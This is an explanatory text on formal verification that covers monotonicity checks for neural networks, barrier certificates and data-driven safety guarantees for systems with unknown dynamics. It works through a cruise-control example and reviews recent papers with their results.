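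A ReLU network can be checked with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. These variables determine the network's slope. The solver searches for an input at which the active neurons produce a negative slope. If it proves that none exists, the network is monotone. Sartor and colleagues warn that such checks can take too much computation to be practical.

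*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) shows how to check monotonicity with existing verifiers. Most of these check one run of a network at a time, but monotonicity compares two runs. Boetius and Leue therefore join two copies of the network into a larger one and add a few operations that put the two inputs in the right order and subtract one output from the other. The verifier then only has to show that this difference never has the wrong sign.

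The printed formula constrains the order of only the input of interest and lets the other inputs differ between the two copies of the network. Taken literally, it would reject any network whose output also depends on another input. A check for monotonicity in one input must give both copies the same values for all the others.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, which earlier work had already proved by another route. This means that a pair of inputs whose outputs are in the wrong order is always a short proof that a network is not monotone, but there is in general no short proof that a network is monotone, unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. The asymmetry between refuting and proving monotonicity therefore remains even when the engineer can read every weight.

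The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. For any logical formula of a standard type, Wurm builds a ReLU network g(z) that is zero everywhere if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and reaches 1 somewhere if one does. He then adds an input t between 0 and 1 and considers

ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, the output is always zero, which counts as monotone. If g(z) = 1 for some z, the output at that z falls from 1 to 0 as t rises from 0 to 1. A program that could quickly check monotonicity could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle, which no known algorithm can do.

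Certifying robustness is in the same complexity class as checking monotonicity, and Wurm concludes that the same solvers can do both. The two checks may still take different amounts of time on a particular network. He states that, for networks with sigmoid activations, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution, a problem that researchers believe is harder than any in co-NP.

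This helps explain why verifiers either handle only piecewise linear networks or sometimes fail to reach the right answer. LipVor, which works on smooth networks, sometimes fails in this way.

### Credit scores

In some applications, a model must be monotone whether or not the relationship it models is. Wurm notes that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. For example, missing another payment should not improve a loan applicant's score.

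Monotonicity is a requirement on the lender's model here, so the lender can meet it by choosing a monotone design or verifying that a trained network is monotone, without proving anything about how borrowers behave. Suppose 8% of borrowers with two missed payments default, but only 6% of those with three, because the lender contacts the second group and arranges easier terms. A monotone model that uses only the number of missed payments must be wrong by at least one percentage point for one of the groups. The lender may accept this error because the rule is fair and easy to explain.

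As with a surrogate, the corner rule then bounds only the model's predictions. To bound the actual default rate by checking only the worst case, the lender would need evidence that this rate is also monotone in the same inputs.

Requiring a model's risk score to be monotone in missed payments only restricts how it scores applicants who are otherwise identical. Someone who misses a payment may have more money left in the bank, and if the model counts savings in his favour, his risk score can fall. This doesn't violate monotonicity in either input, because both changed at once. A regulator who wants to rule this out has to specify which inputs can change together, and how, and require that the score not fall when they change that way.

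## How are the assumptions used for systems with unknown dynamics?

Many safety claims concern what a machine does over hours of operation, and one evaluation shows only a single step. The state of a machine is the list of numbers that determines what it does next, such as its speed and temperature. If x is the present state and u an outside input, such as a gust of wind, the state one step later is

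x⁺ = f(x, u).

The function f is called the system's dynamics. The engineer often has no usable formula for f, but she may be able to start the machine in a chosen state and record the next state. The machine is safe if no run from any allowed starting state ever enters an unsafe state. But the engineer can observe only finitely many runs, all of finite length.

Suppose that a car must never exceed 30 m/s, the speed at which it needs 120 m to stop. It starts at any speed from 0 to 20 m/s, and a cruise control then changes its speed once a second. The next speed is

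f(v) = 0.8v + 5,

but the engineer doesn't know this formula. From 20 m/s, the car goes to 21, 21.8 and 22.44 m/s, and gradually approaches 25 m/s. The speed never stops rising, so no recording of this run, however long, proves by itself that the car stays below 30 m/s.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate replaces the claim about endless runs with conditions on single steps. It is a function B that gives every state a number, together with a threshold c, such that

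- B(x) ≤ c for every allowed starting state x,
- B(x) > c for every unsafe state x,
- if B(x) ≤ c, then B(f(x, u)) ≤ c, for every state x and every input u.

A run starts at or below the threshold and no step can take it above, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

For the car, B(v) = v with a threshold of 28 is a valid certificate. The engineer can check the first two conditions without any data, because they don't involve f. The last condition requires f(v) ≤ 28 for every speed from 0 to 28 m/s. This holds because the next speed is at most f(28) = 27.4, but the condition covers infinitely many speeds and f is unknown. She therefore has to prove a bound from finitely many evaluations again, this time that f(v) − 28 is at most 0.

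If she doesn't know a suitable B, she chooses a formula with adjustable coefficients and lets a solver fit them to the data. The last condition is awkward for a solver because it applies only where B(x) ≤ c, and this region changes with the coefficients. Many methods therefore use a stricter condition, requiring B(f(x, u)) ≤ B(x) in every state. B(v) = v fails this condition because a slow car speeds up, but B(v) = max(v, 25) meets it. Samari and colleagues describe a relaxation that lets B rise by a limited amount for a few steps, provided that B is no higher at the end of any k consecutive steps than at the start. They also point out that a failed search for a certificate does not show whether the system is safe.

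### Random starting states

Samari and colleagues sort guarantees from data into statistical, Lipschitz-based and structural ones, and the car can go through all three. Their first theorem is about the scenario approach, with the certificate's k coefficients θ as the design. The conditions on the certificate become one function h(x, θ), convex in θ, which must be at most 0 in every state x. The engineer runs the system for one step from each of n independently drawn states and chooses θ to make the largest sampled value of h, called μ, as small as possible. If n satisfies

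Σ (n choose i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to k,

then with confidence 1 − δ, a newly drawn state has a value of h above μ with probability at most ε. When μ is 0 or less, the certificate's conditions fail on at most a share ε of states.

If the certificate for the car is fixed in advance, k is 0 and the formula becomes the zero-failure bound, so 299 random speeds without a failure support a bound of 1% with 95% confidence. A quadratic certificate for a machine with ten state variables has 66 coefficients, so k is 66, and the survey's simpler formula, n ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + k + 1)/ε, requires about 14,000 runs for the same bound and confidence.

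A small share of bad states can do more harm here than in a single evaluation, because the system may move towards them. Suppose a fault makes the car jump to 31 m/s whenever its speed is within 0.1 m/s of 25. This faulty band makes up 0.7% of the range from 0 to 28 m/s. 299 random checks have a 12% chance of missing it entirely, and the engineer's bound of 1% on the share of bad speeds is then correct. But the cruise control brings the car towards 25 m/s, so from any allowed start the car enters the faulty band within 25 seconds, and a second later it is travelling at 31 m/s.

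### A grid and a Lipschitz constant

The survey's second theorem removes the violation probability. Suppose that h has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to the state, and that every state lies within a distance ϱ of a checked one. If

μ + L·ϱ ≤ 0,

then h is at most 0 in every state. This is the margin rule with one margin for the whole domain. If the system is deterministic and the measurements are exact, the result needs no confidence level.

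Suppose the engineer knows that the car's next speed changes by at most 2 m/s for each 1 m/s change in its present speed. She divides the range from 0 to 28 m/s into 28 cells, each 1 m/s wide, and runs the car for one second from the middle of each. The highest next speed is 27 m/s, starting from 27.5 m/s, so μ is −1. Since L·ϱ is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the condition only just holds. With 14 cells, μ would be −1.4 and L·ϱ would be 2, so the check would fail. She learns whether her cells are small enough only after the runs, whereas the scenario approach fixes the number of runs beforehand.

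The theorem also covers random starting states, but then a confidence level remains. Let κ(r) be a lower bound on the probability that a draw lands within r of any given state. If h exceeded μ + L·r at some state, it would exceed μ throughout the ball of radius r around it, and the violation probability would be at least κ(r). Suppose the n draws limit the violation probability to ι with confidence 1 − δ. Then r can't be larger than κ⁻¹(ι), and the condition becomes

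μ + L·κ⁻¹(ι) ≤ 0.

The Lipschitz constant lets us conclude from a small violation probability that there are no violations, but the bound on that probability holds only with confidence 1 − δ. An unlucky draw can leave a wide gap between the sampled points, with a violation inside it.

For the car, 299 uniform draws limit ι to 1%. A speed at the end of the range has neighbours on one side only, so κ(r) = r/28 and κ⁻¹(ι) is 0.28 m/s. Multiplying this by L gives 0.56, and μ is never above −0.6, so the certificate passes with 95% confidence. The engineer would not need a confidence level if she measured the greatest distance from any speed to the nearest draw and used it as ϱ, because the grid condition would then apply. This distance is easy to measure for one state variable but hard for many.

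### Which constant, and who supplies it

L is a Lipschitz constant of h, which depends on both the certificate B and the unknown dynamics f. If B has a constant L_B and f has a constant L_f, then B(f(x)) has a constant of at most L_B·L_f, and B(f(x)) − B(x) has one of at most L_B·(L_f + 1). The engineer can calculate L_B because she chose B, but L_f depends on the machine's unknown dynamics. If the inputs also vary, the grid has to cover them and the constant has to hold for changes in them.

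The user has to supply a value for L, from physical limits or the controller's design. Estimating L from the recorded runs would only give a lower bound.

A constant that is too large requires extra runs, but one that is too small can produce a false certificate. The car with the fault near 25 m/s passes all 28 checks because the nearest ones are at 24.5 and 25.5 m/s. An engineer who assumes L = 2 certifies that the car never exceeds 28 m/s, but it reaches 31 m/s in every run that lasts long enough. No finite Lipschitz constant is valid across the jump, and the engineer can't tell this from the calculation.

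### Known structure

Structural guarantees rely on knowing something about the form of f. If the engineer knows that the next speed is a·v + b, three readings from a single run, 20, 21 and 21.8 m/s, determine that a = 0.8 and b = 5. For a linear system with n state variables and m inputs, she needs to record at least n + m steps of one run. The run must also be varied enough that the matrix whose columns hold the state and input at each step has rank n + m. In the speed example, b is the coefficient of an input that is always 1. A car that starts at exactly 25 m/s stays at that speed, so its readings do not determine a and b.

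This method needs no restarts, but the system must have the assumed form. Starting from 20 m/s, the faulty car gives exactly the same readings as the car without the fault for 18 seconds.

Monotonicity is a weaker kind of structure. A system is monotone if

x ≤ x′ and u ≤ u′ imply f(x, u) ≤ f(x′, u′).

If one run starts at or below the speed of another, and its inputs are never higher, its speed stays at or below the other's at every later step. The run from 20 m/s is therefore an upper bound on all runs from lower speeds for as long as the engineer records it. To get a bound that holds forever, she starts the car at 28 m/s instead. One second later it has slowed to 27.4 m/s, so no run that starts at or below 28 m/s ever exceeds 28 m/s.

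| What the engineer knows about the car | Steps she observes | Where the 28 m/s condition is proven |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 299, random speeds | at all but 1% of speeds, with 95% confidence |
| Slope at most 2 | 299, random speeds | at every speed, with 95% confidence |
| Slope at most 2 | 28, on a grid | at every speed |
| Linear | 2, in one run | at every speed |
| Monotone | 1, from 28 m/s | at every speed |

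If a downhill road can add up to 0.5 m/s each second, the monotone check still needs only one step, which starts at 28 m/s on the steepest downhill road and ends at 27.9 m/s. The Lipschitz grid would need a second axis for the road's slope.

### Monotone neural certificates

Engineers rarely know a certificate in advance when a system has many state variables. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi and colleagues train a neural network to be one. They assume that the system is monotone, that a simulator can start it in any state with any input, and that every state above an unsafe state is also unsafe. A limit on traffic density meets this last assumption, but a rule that a car must stay between 10 and 30 m/s does not, because 15 m/s is safe and lies above the unsafe speed of 5 m/s.

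Under these assumptions, they prove that the system is safe if and only if it has a monotone barrier certificate. Such a certificate implies safety by the ordinary barrier argument. Conversely, if the system is safe, a certificate can be built from the set of all reachable states and all states below them. Let B be low on this set and high elsewhere. B is monotone, and no step leaves the set, because a state below a reachable one moves to a state that is also below a reachable one. The set contains no unsafe state, since any reachable state above an unsafe one would also be unsafe.

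Searching only among monotone certificates therefore loses nothing, and it makes the conditions finite. The engineer covers the states with boxes. For a box with lower corner a and upper corner b, she checks that

if B(a) ≤ c, then B(f(b, u)) ≤ c for the largest inputs u.

Any state x in the box with B(x) ≤ c lies above a, so B(a) ≤ c as well. The check then gives B(f(b, u)) ≤ c, and f(x, u) lies below f(b, u).

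A box that extends far across the threshold fails this check even in a safe system, because its lower corner is inside the threshold and its upper corner is well outside. Alavi and colleagues found this in a model of two road segments, where four boxes were too coarse and the check succeeded only after they were refined into 103,000 boxes. They solved the problem by comparing longer runs. Their condition requires that if B stays at or below c for the first K states of the run from a, it is also at or below c after K steps from b. This is easier to meet in a stable system, because runs from different corners of a box get closer together over time. With K = 100, the original four boxes were enough, and certification took 0.05 seconds.

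The training loss is zero exactly when the network passes every check, so a loss of zero proves safety. Training may never reach zero loss, in which case the algorithm refines the boxes and eventually stops without a proof.

| System | State variables | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | 2 | 2 | 9 | 5 seconds |
| Population model | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
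| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |
| Oscillators linked like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |

Every sample count in the table equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables, so the traffic model needed many samples because its runs were long. The work per sample also varies. One simulated step of the oscillator network updates all 13,659 variables.

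Alavi and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't use monotonicity. Fossil 2.0 looks for counterexamples to a proposed certificate and corrects the certificate. The other method uses a grid and Lipschitz bounds. On the population model with two variables, Fossil took 47.5 seconds and 1,000 samples, and the Lipschitz method took 85.9 seconds and a million samples. With three variables, neither finished within 12 hours. With 50 or more variables, the Lipschitz method ran out of memory.

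Much of this difference comes from the monotonicity assumption, because the other two methods also have to allow for systems that are not monotone. The network design also mattered, since two older monotone designs of about the same size failed to certify the 2,000-variable population model and the traffic model within 12 hours.

The proof that the number of samples grows at most linearly with n requires that the number of boxes doesn't grow with n. The large test systems meet this condition because their starting states and their safe states each form a box with a single upper corner. A limit on the total of many variables would be much harder to handle, because its safe region has no single upper corner and covering it closely can take exponentially many boxes, as with the ten loads on a structure.

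Alavi and colleagues argue that assuming monotonicity loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But this embedding requires a decomposition function like those for mixed-monotone functions, and a simulator of f alone doesn't provide one.

### Networks of monotone parts

Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems*, treat systems that are not monotone as a whole but consist of monotone parts. In one of their examples, the two state variables change as follows:

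x₁⁺ = 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂
x₂⁺ = −0.3x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.9.

Raising x₁ lowers the next value of x₂, so the system isn't monotone. But if the second part receives −x₁ as its input, its output rises with that input and with its own state. Each part is then monotone, and the minus sign moves into the matrix of connections between the parts. The engineer has to know this matrix, but not the dynamics of the parts.

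She gives each part i its own monotone function Bᵢ, called an interval-barrier function. For every box of states and every box of inputs, she runs the part for one step from the upper corners and checks that

Bᵢ(next state) ≤ λ·Bᵢ(lower corner of the state box) + Zᵢ.

λ is a fixed non-negative number, and Zᵢ is an allowance for the influence of the other parts, calculated as a lower bound on a quadratic expression in the part's states and inputs. A condition on the connection matrix ensures that the allowances of all parts add up to zero or less. The sum B of the functions Bᵢ then satisfies B(x⁺) ≤ λ·B(x), so once B is at or below zero, it stays there. If B is also at most zero in every starting state and positive in every unsafe state, it is a barrier certificate for the whole network.

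The largest test was a ring of 50 genes in which each gene's product stimulates the next, except that the last one inhibits the first. Certification took 3,100 samples and 15 minutes. With five genes, it took 310 samples, so the method needed 62 samples per gene at both sizes.

This test was mild. In the model, a gene produces at most 1 unit per unit of time, and its product decays at a rate of ten times its concentration. All concentrations start at or below 0.2 and at these rates can never rise above that, while the unsafe region begins at 0.8. The unsafe region also contains only states in which all 50 concentrations are at least 0.8 at once, a product form that the theory requires. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out that a single concentration exceeds 0.8.

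Alavi and colleagues argue that Lipschitz-based methods for networks need dense grids and a lot of computation to estimate constants, but they don't report measurements comparing those methods with their own. The number of samples is therefore evidence that their method scales on this network, but not that it beats a Lipschitz method on the same problem.

### Restarting a real machine

Nearly all of these methods require the engineer to start the system in states of her choice. She can bring a car to 28 different speeds, but she can't set a power grid to thousands of prescribed states. Samari and colleagues describe independent runs as slow, costly and disruptive, and say that Lipschitz methods usually need more of them. Monotonicity reduces the number of starts but makes each one more extreme. The decisive check for the car begins at 28 m/s, close to the limit, and for a road network it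 may begin with every segment near its highest permitted density.

Samari and colleagues conclude that the statistical and Lipschitz methods are mainly suited to simulators, which engineers can restart as often as they like. Both monotone methods also assume access to a simulator. The certificate then proves that the simulated system is safe. The program from the cart experiment that lacked a wall would qualify as a simulator, but a certificate for it would not rule out collisions with the wall.

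A certificate with some margin can still hold if the simulator's error is small enough. In the car's simulator, no speed up to 28 m/s leads to a next speed above 27.4 m/s. If the real next speed is never more than 0.6 m/s higher than the simulated one, a real car that starts at or below 28 m/s never exceeds it. Errors can accumulate over longer runs, but the cruise control shrinks each deviation by a fifth every second, so an error of 0.1 m/s per step never adds up to more than 0.5 m/s. Without this damping, a certificate based on comparing runs of 50,000 steps may hold only if the error in each step is tiny.

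The limit on the simulator's error has to hold in every state, but the engineer can compare the simulator with the real machine in only a few. The difference between the two is another unknown function, so she also needs an assumption about it, such as a Lipschitz constant.

If the real machine is known to be monotone, the engineer can use the simulator to find a certificate and then repeat only the decisive checks on the machine itself. For the car, the check is to drive for one second, starting at 28 m/s on the steepest road. If the real car ends that second at or below 28 m/s, the certificate holds for it, even if the simulator was wrong at every other speed.
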